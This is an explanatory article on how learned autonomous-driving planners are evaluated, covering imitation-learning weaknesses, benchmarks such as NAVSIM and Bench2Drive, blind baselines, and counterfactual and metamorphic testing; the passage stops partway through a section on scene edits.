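# Testing learned driving planners on rare, counterfactual and out-of-distribution scenarios

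## Learned driving planners and how they are normally tested

A learned driving planner is a computer model that has learned from examples of driving to decide where a car should go next. Older planners follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Researchers usually judge a learned planner by its average score over a large set of recorded or simulated scenes. Many of these scenes are uneventful, as most driving is, so a good average is little evidence of what the planner would do if a child ran out from between parked cars. Researchers therefore also test a planner in scenes that are rare, deliberately altered, or unlike anything in the planner's training data.

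### Inputs, outputs and types of planner

A planner needs information about the road and about the car it is driving, which the literature calls the ego vehicle. In NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, it may use images from eight cameras, points from a laser scanner (lidar) and the ego status, meaning the car's current speed, its acceleration and a route command such as "left" or "straight". It outputs a trajectory, which *DriveDPO* (2025) describes as eight waypoints over the next 4 seconds, or one position on the ground for each half second. Because the waypoints are evenly spaced in time, they specify the car's speed as well as its path, and waypoints that get closer together mean the car is slowing down. A separate controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, though some planners output these commands directly. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and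 colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, reports no clear difference in performance between the two designs.

An end-to-end planner is a single trainable system that turns raw sensor data into a plan. A conventional system passes a list of detected objects to one program that predicts their movements, then passes the predictions to another program that plans. Training an end-to-end planner adjusts all its stages together to improve the final plan. The planner can still have separate stages for detection and prediction. For example, UniAD, a 2023 model used as a baseline in much of this work, detects objects and predicts their motion before planning a trajectory.

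A privileged planner skips perception because the simulator gives it the true position, size and speed of everything nearby, which a real car can only estimate. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner of this type in *PlanT 2.0*. Its input is a list of vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs, and a simple overhead drawing of the road. They chose this form partly because it makes experiments easy. They can move a parked van by changing a few numbers, whereas an end-to-end planner would need new, realistic camera images.

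A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network that already handles images and text, and adds an output for driving. NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. It writes out reasoning and then produces a trajectory of about six seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single models that do all of this from dual systems, in which a slow language model guides a faster planner that produces the trajectory.

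Rule-based planners contain no learned driving behaviour. PDM-Closed, for example, generates candidate trajectories, simulates them and picks the one that scores best on criteria such as collisions and progress. PDM-Lite is a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 on its driving. Both are also privileged, because they rely on true object positions.

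### Imitation learning and its two weaknesses

Most learned planners begin with imitation learning. Engineers collect examples of situations and the actions an expert took in them, where the expert is a human driver or a program such as PDM-Lite. They then train the network to produce outputs close to the expert's. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, treats each recorded moment as an independent example. In real driving, moments are not independent, because what the planner does now affects what it sees next.

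One consequence is that errors compound. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a learner that errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the expert visited. If errors had no after-effects, the expected number over T steps would be Tε. But a mistake can carry the learner into a situation the expert never demonstrated, where every later step may also go wrong, so in the worst case the expected number can reach T²ε. For a planner that makes ten decisions a second for 20 seconds, with one error per thousand decisions, Tε is 0.2 and T²ε is 40. In DAgger, the paper's remedy, the current planner drives and the expert supplies the right action for the situations the planner reaches. The planner is then retrained with those answers added to its training data, and the process repeats.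 If the expert can recover from a single wrong action with few further errors, the planner's expected errors then grow roughly in proportion to T.

This problem was formulated sixteen years ago, and current planners still have it. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On single recorded frames from NAVSIM, the four models with a NAVSIM score planned the turn successfully in 86–95% of cases. When all six drove for themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed an average of 36% of turns, even under a more lenient rule. To look for the cause, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry for three of the planners. On its weaker side, each planner failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had previously passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs. They also applied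 DAgger to a lane-keeping model already trained on driving logs. Its pass rate rose from 51% to 76% on one simulator, where the recorded human drives passed every turn.

The other weakness is causal confusion, in which the planner learns to rely on a cue that accompanies an action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which extra information makes a model drive worse. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model A learns from images that include the dashboard, while model B has the same design and learns from the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both match the recorded driver closely. Model A does so by braking when the light is on, which is almost always right in the recordings because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians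 but model A does not, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

De Haan and colleagues illustrated the effect with the dashboard and also measured it. When they added the previous action to the inputs of models learning simple control tasks and video games, the models needed far more demonstrations or failed outright. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse. They cite an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V that showed the same pattern. A planner that received its own past path as input predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

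A car's speed can mislead a planner in the same way as the dashboard light. Chen and colleagues describe a car waiting at a red light, which has zero speed and a pressed brake for many consecutive frames. The rule "stay stopped if you are stopped" fits nearly all of these frames and fails only when the light turns green. Researchers call this the inertia problem, and they call the habit of repeating one's last action the copycat problem. A shortcut is a cue like this that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. There is some dispute over whether these failures are a separate problem or another form of compounding error. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the cases and concludes that the problem remains unsolved under either name, because each fix has worked only for the instance it was designed for. The exception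 is querying an expert online, which takes a lot of effort.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a reward. This can in principle expose a planner to its own mistakes. *CLEAR* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to end-to-end planners in closed loop. However, Gao and colleagues note that most such training, including that of Alpamayo-R1, still starts from recorded situations.

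### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner predicts a trajectory for a recorded scene, and its prediction does not affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the car in a simulator, which then produces the next view, so the planner must continue from wherever its earlier outputs put the car. Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable and can use real camera images, but they cannot show compounding error. Closed-loop tests can, but they need heavy computation and their images may not look like the real world.

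nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each. Its makers intended it for perception tasks such as object detection, and in about 75% of its scenes the car only has to drive straight on. nuPlan is a much larger set of recordings with its own closed-loop simulator, which tracks the positions of road users but does not draw camera images, so that only privileged planners can drive in it.

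NAVSIM reuses 120 hours of nuPlan's recordings and falls between the two kinds of test. The planner sees one real frame and produces a 4-second trajectory that it cannot revise. A simple simulator then moves the car along that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that holding speed and direction scored 79% on the unfiltered recordings, where human drivers scored 91%. The designers therefore removed the scenes that this policy could solve, and its score fell to 22%. A second version adds traffic that reacts. It also makes the planner produce a second trajectory, using images rendered in advance near the place the human driver had reached.

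*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA, a simulator with game-engine graphics. It covers 44 types of situation, such as a vehicle cutting in or an accident blocking the lane, with five routes for each type. The 220 routes are each about 150 metres long and contain one situation.

### The usual scores

Displacement error is the distance between the planned position and the recorded driver's position at the same moment. The average displacement error (ADE) is its mean over the whole trajectory, and the final displacement error (FDE) is its value at the last waypoint. Many nuScenes papers call displacement error L2 error. It penalises any departure from the recording, even a safe one, so a planner that merges early scores worse if the human merged late. Collision rate is the share of cases in which the planned or driven path hits something.

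NAVSIM's PDM score, named after the family of rule-based planners to which PDM-Closed belongs, judges the outcome of the short simulation:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. If either is 0, the score for that scene is 0. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car keeps a safe margin throughout, C measures comfort, and EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered with PDM-Closed's estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 60% of that progress scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.83. The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS, which also covers factors such as traffic lights and driving direction.

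Bench2Drive takes its Driving Score from CARLA. It multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averages the results over all routes. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 (90 × 0.7) if it runs one, and 44.1 if it runs two. The penalty factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The stricter Success Rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time and without a violation. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) defines it as the share of routes with a Driving Score of exactly 100. HiP-AD, a strong camera-based planner, has a Driving Score of 86.77 and a Success Rate of 69.09%.

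*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results. Across seven planners, it found no significant relation between L2 error and Driving Score (rank correlation −0.36, where a useful measure would be close to −1). Across eight planners, the PDM score and the Driving Score gave nearly the same ranking (correlation 0.90). Eight is a small sample, however, and even if the ranking is correct, every planner on the list could still be poor at something, as the failed turns in *LaWanle* suggest.

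Driving Scores from different papers also need to be compared with care. Wang and colleagues point out that one planner, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 or 73.86 on Bench2Drive depending on which of two rules for slow driving is used. Training data matters too. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested five privileged planners on the Bench2Drive routes, and the best of them, PLUTO, scored 64.74, well below HiP-AD, which uses only cameras. Replacing PLUTO's true object data with features from the camera-based planner VAD lowered its score only to 61.37, and giving VAD the true data raised its score from 44.31 to 48.76, so perfect knowledge of the surroundings helped these two planners only a little. Yet PlanT 2.0, also privileged, scores 92.4 on the same benchmark. It learned from a different and stronger expert, PDM-Lite, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

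### Rare, unfamiliar, counterfactual and adversarial scenes

Research on unusual scenes often conflates four ideas. A rare scene seldom occurs on the road, and the many kinds of rare scene that together matter for safety make up the long tail. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), scene is unlike a planner's training data, so the same scene can be OOD for one planner but not for another. A counterfactual scene is a copy of an existing scene, called the source scene, in which the researcher has changed one thing and kept the rest. An adversarial scene comes from a search for something that makes the planner fail, for instance by adjusting the paths of nearby cars until the planner crashes.

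A scene that is rare on the road can still be familiar to a planner from its training data. Most drivers rarely meet a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car, but this is one of Bench2Drive's 44 scenario types, which the official training data covers about evenly. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) says that planners also see the benchmark's test towns during training, and therefore treats Bench2Drive as closer to a training benchmark than to a test of generalisation.

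Common situations can also be OOD. Roundabouts are common in Britain but OOD for a planner whose training data comes from a city without any. Gerstenecker and colleagues measured something similar when they trained PlanT 2.0 without Town13, one of CARLA's towns, and then tested it there. A version of the Driving Score adapted to long routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Part of the drop may be because the training data was less varied without Town13, which had supplied almost 40% of it.

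Counterfactual scenes need not be rare or difficult. In another experiment, Gerstenecker and colleagues moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite one, which should make driving easier, but PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around their original position. Adversarial scenes are designed to be difficult, so the share that a planner fails depends on how hard the testers searched for failures and does not estimate how often the planner would fail in ordinary traffic.

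### Accuracy and responsiveness

The scores above measure how good a plan or a drive is in a given scene. Responsiveness is whether the plan changes in the right direction and by enough when something relevant changes, so assessing it requires a pair of scenes. Suppose a planner always slows down at a certain junction. People often cross there, so the human drivers in the recordings usually slowed down too, and the planner's displacement error is small whether or not it has detected the pedestrian in front of it. When nobody is crossing, it makes slightly less progress, and its PDM score for the scene might drop to the 0.83 worked out earlier. Over a few hundred passes through the junction, its average score could match that of a planner that detects pedestrians and brakes for them.

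A researcher can tell the two planners apart by removing only the pedestrian from a scene and comparing each planner's plans before and after. The planner with the habit produces the same plan both times. The habit becomes harmful when someone crosses where people seldom do, or when the car has to stop rather than just slow down. Real planners can pick up similar habits. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found in *Driving on Memory* that a planner with no view of the current traffic drove more cautiously in places where traffic is usually dense.

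## Whether a high score requires seeing the traffic

Before testing how a planner reacts to traffic, researchers need to know whether its benchmark score depends on seeing any. They can check with a blind baseline, a planner that receives no information about the other road users in the current scene and sometimes none about the road. If it scores almost as well as planners with cameras, a high score on that benchmark is little evidence that a planner reacts to traffic.

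### Blind planners on nuScenes and nuPlan

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a blind baseline called AD-MLP from a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Its only input is 21 numbers giving the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, the most accurate camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD had a slightly lower collision rate (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference was only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also unreliable. It rounded positions to a half-metre grid, so it counted about 2% of the human drivers' own trajectories as collisions. Zhai and colleagues wanted to question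 the test, and they called AD-MLP "an impractical toy" that could not work on real roads.

AD-MLP had some help from the recordings, because its past positions came from a human driver who was responding to traffic, and its command depended on where that driver went next. "Left", for example, meant that the car moved more than 2 m to the left over the following three seconds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) removed the past positions in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, and the resulting model, Ego-MLP, had an error of 0.35 m. VAD and UniAD came close to this (0.37 m and 0.46 m) only when their planning stages also received the ego status. Without any ego status, their errors were 1.25 m and 1.03 m, worse than the 0.83 m of a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed. Li and colleagues attributed this partly to the large share of straight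 driving in nuScenes (73.9% by their count), where the car's current motion predicts the next three seconds well.

Li and colleagues also altered the inputs of the trained VAD model without retraining it. When they replaced all its camera images with blank ones, its object detection score fell to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed it received as input raised the error to 3.19 m. They concluded that the ego status dominates the plan. The L2 error supports this, but the blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, so VAD was making some use of its cameras. Part of its response to the altered speed was also correct, since a slower car should plan a shorter path. Ego-MLP did worse than UniAD on a new measure, the share of plans that cross a kerb (2.93% against 1.59%).

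Papers such as *CLEAR* and *dVLM-AD* (2025) still report nuScenes scores. *dVLM-AD* lists Ego-MLP's 0.35 m in the same table as planners that use cameras.

A similar result came from nuPlan, where planners receive true object positions. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested PDM-Open, an MLP given only the car's recent motion and the centreline of its route for the next 120 m. PDM-Open had no information about other vehicles, yet it scored 86 out of 100 in open loop, ahead of two much more complex learned planners at 82 and 83. In closed loop with reactive traffic it scored only 54, while a simple car-following rule scored 77. Adding past motion to a version without the centreline raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. The experiments on causal confusion showed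 the same pattern, with extra information about past motion improving prediction but harming driving.

A blind planner can also pass a test by luck. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), PDM-Open got past a parked car because it had failed to follow a curve in the centreline.

### How NAVSIM and Bench2Drive responded

NAVSIM's designers knew of these results and filtered out the easiest scenes. They also removed scenes in which the human driver's trajectory scored below 80%, since many of them had labelling errors. They took the left, straight or right command from the lane map, so that it no longer revealed what the driver did next. On the remaining test scenes, about 12,000 in all, *NAVSIM* reports a PDM score of 65.6 for an MLP given only the ego status, 83.4 to 84.0 for planners with sensors, and 94.8 for the human driver. TransFuser, one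 of the planners with sensors, lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points when the designers retrained it without speed and acceleration. They concluded that blind planners could no longer compete.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, NAVSIMv2, which adds a stage where the planner must plan from several new start points, some up to 2 m to the side of the human driver's position. The score for this stage is an average that gives the most weight to the start points nearest the end of the planner's first plan. The final score is the product of the two stage scores, which is one reason NAVSIMv2 scores look low. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage.

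Bench2Drive's routes are harder for a blind planner. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* reports that AD-MLP completes none of them without a violation and has a Driving Score of 18.05, while the paper's own camera-based planner has a Success Rate of 72%. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark with more varied driving than nuScenes, AD-MLP had both the highest open-loop L2 error and the worst closed-loop results of the planners tested. This suggests that AD-MLP did well on nuScenes largely because the scenes were easy, and that an open-loop test on harder scenes can expose a blind planner.

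### Replacing the cameras with memories of the same place

A planner that receives only the ego status has no information about the traffic or where the road goes, so either gap could explain its failures. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens and colleagues separated the two by giving a planner information about the place but none about the current traffic.

Löwens and colleagues started from DrivoR, a camera-based planner. Its image encoder turns the views from four cameras into 64 tokens, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene. One part of the planner uses the tokens and the ego status to propose 64 trajectories, and another scores them and selects the best. To build the memory version, MemoryDrivoR, the researchers ran the encoder over every frame in NAVSIM's training set and stored the tokens with the car's position and heading. In a test scene, MemoryDrivoR receives no images.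 It retrieves up to ten stored frames from within 20 m, each from a different drive, along with their positions relative to the car. A small network compresses each frame from 64 tokens to eight, and these replace the camera tokens. Most of the retrieved frames come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene.

A stored frame can show the lanes, the crossings and some indication of how busy the place tends to be, but not the current vehicles, pedestrians, traffic light colours or weather. It may contain traces of vehicles from the earlier drive, so Löwens and colleagues trained separate decoders to test what could be recovered from the tokens. Compression lowered the decoders' average precision for road users from 10.9 to 7.9 but hardly changed it for map features (49.7 to 49.1).

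DrivoR had learned to plan from current images, so Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner on memories, starting from DrivoR's weights and making five passes through the NAVSIM data. For Bench2Drive, they trained their own version of DrivoR for 20 passes and then the memory version for another 20. They also tested DrivoR with only the ego status, without cameras or memories. Without further training, they ran the NAVSIM planners on RealEngine and HUGSIM, two closed-loop simulators that render images from reconstructions of real streets.

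| Test | Measure | Cameras | No cameras | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | PDM score | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIMv2 | EPDMS | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive | Success Rate | 30.5% | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| Bench2Drive | Driving Score | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| RealEngine, open loop | PDM score | 86.6 | 65.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | PDM score | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, inserted road users | PDM score | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |
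| HUGSIM | HUGSIM driving score | 36.4 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

On NAVSIMv1, removing the cameras lowered DrivoR's score by 20.8 points, and adding the memories restored 18.2 of them. MemoryDrivoR scored higher than two VLAs with cameras, AutoVLA (89.1) and ReCogDrive (90.8). The memories restored about the same proportion on NAVSIMv2. The gap that NAVSIM's designers had found between blind planners and planners with sensors therefore seems to have come mostly from knowledge of the road. On Bench2Drive, the memories restored only 7.1 of the 28.1 percentage points of Success Rate lost by removing the cameras.

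The Bench2Drive comparison probably understates how much seeing the traffic helps on that benchmark, because DrivoR is a weak planner there. Löwens and colleagues also helped the two blind versions, which often stayed parked, by making them select the trajectory with the most predicted progress. This raised MemoryDrivoR's Driving Score from 26.6 to 34.7.

### Why NAVSIM needs so little information about traffic

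The ego status in NAVSIM comes from a human driver who could see the road. If the driver has started to brake for a red light, the planner receives that braking as an input. A car travelling at 8 m/s that slows by 2 m/s every second will stop after 4 seconds, which is the length of the test, so the planner only has to continue the driver's braking. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light or before a crossing. The ego status already showed braking in most of them, and the memories supplied the position of the crossing.

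Caution also helps, because a slower car meets fewer other road users in only 4 seconds. MemoryDrivoR drives more slowly than DrivoR, especially where traffic is usually dense. It avoided at-fault collisions almost as well as DrivoR (98.3 against 99.0) and lost most of its points on progress (86.0 against 90.0).

The second stage of NAVSIMv2 does not remove these advantages. Cao and colleagues discarded start points where the car would already be breaking a rule, and they gave each remaining one a plausible motion history matched from human driving. The planner therefore restarts with a sensible ego status, and most of its earlier mistakes do not carry over. This is compatible with the high correlation they found with closed-loop scores. Their 83 planners ranged from constant-speed rules to PDM-Closed, and a score can rank such different planners roughly correctly without depending much on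 whether they see traffic.

RealEngine gives some evidence about the role of the ego status. Its open-loop and closed-loop tests use the same 14 NAVSIM scenes and the same short horizon, but in closed loop the speed and acceleration come from the planner's own driving after the first step. MemoryDrivoR dropped from 87.1 in open loop to 72.3 in closed loop, while DrivoR with cameras rose slightly. Fourteen scenes is a small sample, but the result fits the explanation that MemoryDrivoR had relied on the human driver's recorded motion. In Bench2Drive, that motion is unavailable even at the first step, because every route starts with the car standing still.

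RealEngine also has 21 tests with road users inserted into the scene. MemoryDrivoR scored 28.1 on these, below the version with no cameras and no memories, and collisions accounted for most of the loss. It also scored lower than that version in 28 tests where two copies of the planner shared the road (43.4 against 51.9). This is probably because the version without memories drives so hesitantly that it has fewer collisions, while MemoryDrivoR's memories of the road let it keep driving even though it cannot detect other road users.

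A longer drive does not necessarily make vision more important. MemoryDrivoR's HUGSIM episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, yet it scored only 4.2 points below DrivoR with cameras. Löwens and colleagues suggest that this is because the 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight. The comparison is also weak because all three versions scored poorly.

Breaking the results down by type of situation makes the difference between the benchmarks clearer. On Bench2Drive routes involving pedestrians or cyclists, MemoryDrivoR had a Driving Score of 28.2 and DrivoR had 64.5. On NAVSIMv1, the largest gap for any type was 2.7 points, in scenes with a vehicle ahead, and MemoryDrivoR did slightly better than DrivoR in the 135 scenes with a merging vehicle. On NAVSIMv2, the gaps were around 6 points for merging vehicles and pedestrians, but only 0.4 for red lights.

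### Whether the planner had memorised the test locations

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive use many of the same places for training and testing, so a camera-based planner might score well because it had memorised the test streets. Löwens and colleagues checked this with the ordinary camera version of DrivoR. They removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data, keeping about 80% of the data, and tested on Pittsburgh alone. The planner scored 42.7 on NAVSIMv2, compared with 39.0 for the version trained on every city. When they removed Town11 and Town13 from the Bench2Drive training data, the Success Rate in those towns rose from 24.1% to 27.7%.

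Memorised streets are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's scores. DrivoR could still be inferring the road layout from the images in an unfamiliar city, as it should. The memory experiment suggests that the layout and the ego status are enough for most of a NAVSIM score. The finding may not hold for other planners. PlanT 2.0's score on long routes fell by more than half when it drove in a town left out of its training data, although it had also lost a larger share of that data.

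### What a blind planner's score can prove

MemoryDrivoR's score shows that a planner can do well on NAVSIM without reacting to the traffic. It does not show that DrivoR ignores traffic, because MemoryDrivoR is a separate planner, retrained to work without current images. As with the two planners at the junction in the previous section, DrivoR may be braking for a pedestrian and MemoryDrivoR from a pattern learned in training, and NAVSIM would give them nearly the same score. DrivoR's large advantage on Bench2Drive suggests that it does use current traffic when a test requires it, at least in the version trained for that benchmark.

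To find out what a particular planner uses, researchers have to change its input without changing the planner, as Li and colleagues did with VAD. Blank images are a crude change, however, because they are unlike anything in the planner's training data and remove the road along with the traffic. A worse plan could be a response to the unfamiliar input or the missing road rather than the missing traffic. If the road was empty, an unchanged plan may have been correct. Removing one pedestrian from an otherwise identical scene avoids most of these problems.

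A blind planner's failure also doesn't show that planners with cameras react to traffic. NAVSIM's blind planner, an ego-status MLP, avoided at-fault collisions in most scenes (93.0, compared with 97.7 for TransFuser) but often drove off the road (77.3, compared with 92.8). A planner that could see the kerbs but not the traffic could have closed much of the gap between them.

### Running blind baselines

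A good check uses several blind baselines, each with slightly more information than the last. The table below gives NAVSIM scores for four. The constant-velocity scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboards. Löwens and colleagues ran the other three baselines, including a version of DrivoR with a detailed map in place of its cameras.

| Planner's input | NAVSIMv1 | NAVSIMv2 | What a score close to the camera version's would suggest |
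|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 20.7 | 11.5 | Most scenes need no decision |
| Ego status | 72.9 | 28.3 | The car's current motion gives away the manoeuvre |
| Ego status and map | 86.6 | 40.8 | Knowing the road layout is enough |
| Ego status and memory | 91.1 | 45.0 | Layout and typical conditions are enough |
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | (for comparison) |

The blind versions should have the same design as the planner with cameras. The ego-status row above is DrivoR without cameras. A basic MLP with the same kind of input scores only 66.4 on NAVSIMv1 and 14.2 on NAVSIMv2, so using it as the blind version would make both benchmarks look much more dependent on vision than they are.

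The memory baseline is the most informative of the four and the hardest to run, because it needs repeated drives through the same places and accurate positions. NAVSIM's official inputs omit absolute positions, so Löwens and colleagues had to add them. The requirements are not extreme, though. MemoryDrivoR still scored 89.8 on NAVSIMv1 with a single stored frame per scene, and 86.9 with ten frames but position errors typical of consumer equipment. Without repeated drives, a map baseline is the next best choice.

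No standard exists for how large the gap between blind planners and planners with cameras should be. It should be at least several times larger than the variation between training runs, and larger than the differences between planners that researchers want to explain. *NAVSIM* reports a standard deviation of 0.56 points across three training runs of TransFuser. If other planners vary by a similar amount, a 1.5-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance. DrivoR's 2.6-point advantage over MemoryDrivoR is probably real, but it leaves little room to rank planners by how well they react to traffic.

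Recent planners already score near the top of that range. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.2 on NAVSIMv1 for a camera-based planner, just below the human driver's 94.8. The planner beat the paper's comparison version of DrivoR by 1.1 points, mostly through better progress. That may be a real improvement in driving, but it is little evidence that the planner reacts better to other road users.

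The gap is much larger on Bench2Drive, where MemoryDrivoR scores 9.5% and the best camera-based planner mentioned above scores 72%. But a planner can score low there for reasons other than poor vision. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, the best of five planners given true object positions had a Success Rate of only 35.9%. The gap also varies between situations. MemoryDrivoR completed all five routes in which a vehicle cuts in from a motorway slip road, because it had learned to slow down before every merge. Success on those routes doesn't show whether a planner saw the other vehicle, so researchers should compare blind and camera-based planners separately for each type of situation.

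The same applies to tests that researchers add to make up for NAVSIM's limits. *ManeuverFlow* (2026), for example, also reports results on WorldEngine, a set of 288 high-risk scenes rebuilt from NAVSIM's recordings, in which the planner must replan as the scene develops. A blind planner may still get through some of these scenes by driving slowly, and running one would show which ones.

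## Choosing what to change and what the planner should do

Removing a pedestrian from a scene tests a planner only if the tester knows what the planner should do next. If a red light also requires the car to stop, the right plan is the same with or without the pedestrian. Before building any scenes, the tester therefore has to decide what to change, what to keep and which responses to accept as correct.

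### Turning a worry into a test

The tester first needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "This planner may be bad with pedestrians" is too vague to test, but "the planner stops for an adult on a zebra crossing whenever it has room to stop" is specific enough. To test the second claim, the tester changes only whether the adult is present and keeps everything else the same, as in any counterfactual scene. The tester also writes down an acceptable response to each version of the scene. For example, the plan might have to end at least 1 m before the crossing if the adult is present, and reach the far side within 3 seconds if not.

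Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and the expected link between the two outputs a metamorphic relation. It suits driving because a scene usually has many acceptable trajectories, but people can often agree on how the output should differ between two scenes. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive such relations from written traffic rules. Three testing experts then used a five-point scale to rate how well each relation matched its rule.

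A relation can sound reasonable and still be wrong for some scenes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep the same steering when more road users appear. That holds if they appear behind the car, but not if one of them is standing where the car was about to go. The tester has to add conditions like these to the relation, or the test will count a correct swerve as a failure.

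A test should also specify the direction and size of the expected response. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into recorded scenes, describes plans that changed a lot after the edit but moved the wrong way, or not far enough to avoid the hazard. Scoring these planners by the distance between their plans before and after the edit would make them look responsive. A better pass criterion is based on the scene, for example on how much clearance the new plan leaves around the hazard.

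### Response tests and invariance tests

A response test changes the scene in a way that should change the plan, and an invariance test changes it in a way that should not. A planner that brakes whenever anything new appears in view passes every response test in which braking is right. Only an invariance test, such as adding a litter bin on the pavement, exposes the problem. A planner that ignores everything passes the litter bin test but fails when the tester adds a pedestrian in the road.

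The tester should score the source scene as well, because a planner that crawls along everywhere would also stop for the pedestrian.

Excessive caution does occur in practice. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) examines vision-language models that had learned from examples of counterfactual reasoning about driving. The researchers inserted either neutral text or text about hazards into videos of normal, accident-free driving and counted how often each model wrongly chose to stop or slow down. Models without the counterfactual training made this mistake 0.7 to 5 percentage points more often with the hazard text than with the neutral text, while models with the training made it 6.5 to 14.2 points more often with the neutral text. The models with the training also made fewer sideways manoeuvres in general driving. In a test using only hazards, this general caution could have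 looked like better recognition of danger.

An invariance test needs a tolerance, since even a harmless edit will move most plans by a few centimetres. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets a permitted error for each relation. One relation keeps the lane's direction and slightly alters the background, and another narrows the lane. Both require the output to stay within the permitted error. In the narrower lane, that requirement makes sense for steering but not for speed, because a careful driver might well slow down. One edit can therefore be an invariance test for one part of the plan and a response test for another.

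### Changing appearance, layout or other road users

Changes in appearance affect the images but not the road or traffic. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added strong fog, snow, brightness and random noise to nuScenes images. UniAD's L2 error rose from 0.94 m to 1.18 m in snow, and its collision rate rose from 0.29% to 0.97%. For another planner, CoIRL-AD, L2 error barely changed (0.63 m to 0.64 m), but the collision rate nearly tripled, from 0.18% to 0.53%. These low rates are based on few collisions, but they suggest that a planner can become less safe with little change in L2 error.

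L2 error is also a questionable measure here because the human driver in the recording was not driving through the added snow, so a planner that sensibly slowed down would deviate further from the recorded trajectory. A change in brightness is a fair invariance test as long as the road remains easy to see. In heavy fog or snow, the car should slow down, and the tester has to specify by how much.

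A tester can change the layout, for example by closing a lane, moving roadworks or parking a van across the car's path. The recorded human trajectory may then run through an obstacle, so the tester needs a new reference. In Gerstenecker and colleagues' roadworks test of PlanT 2.0, the correct behaviour was obvious because the car's own lane was clear.

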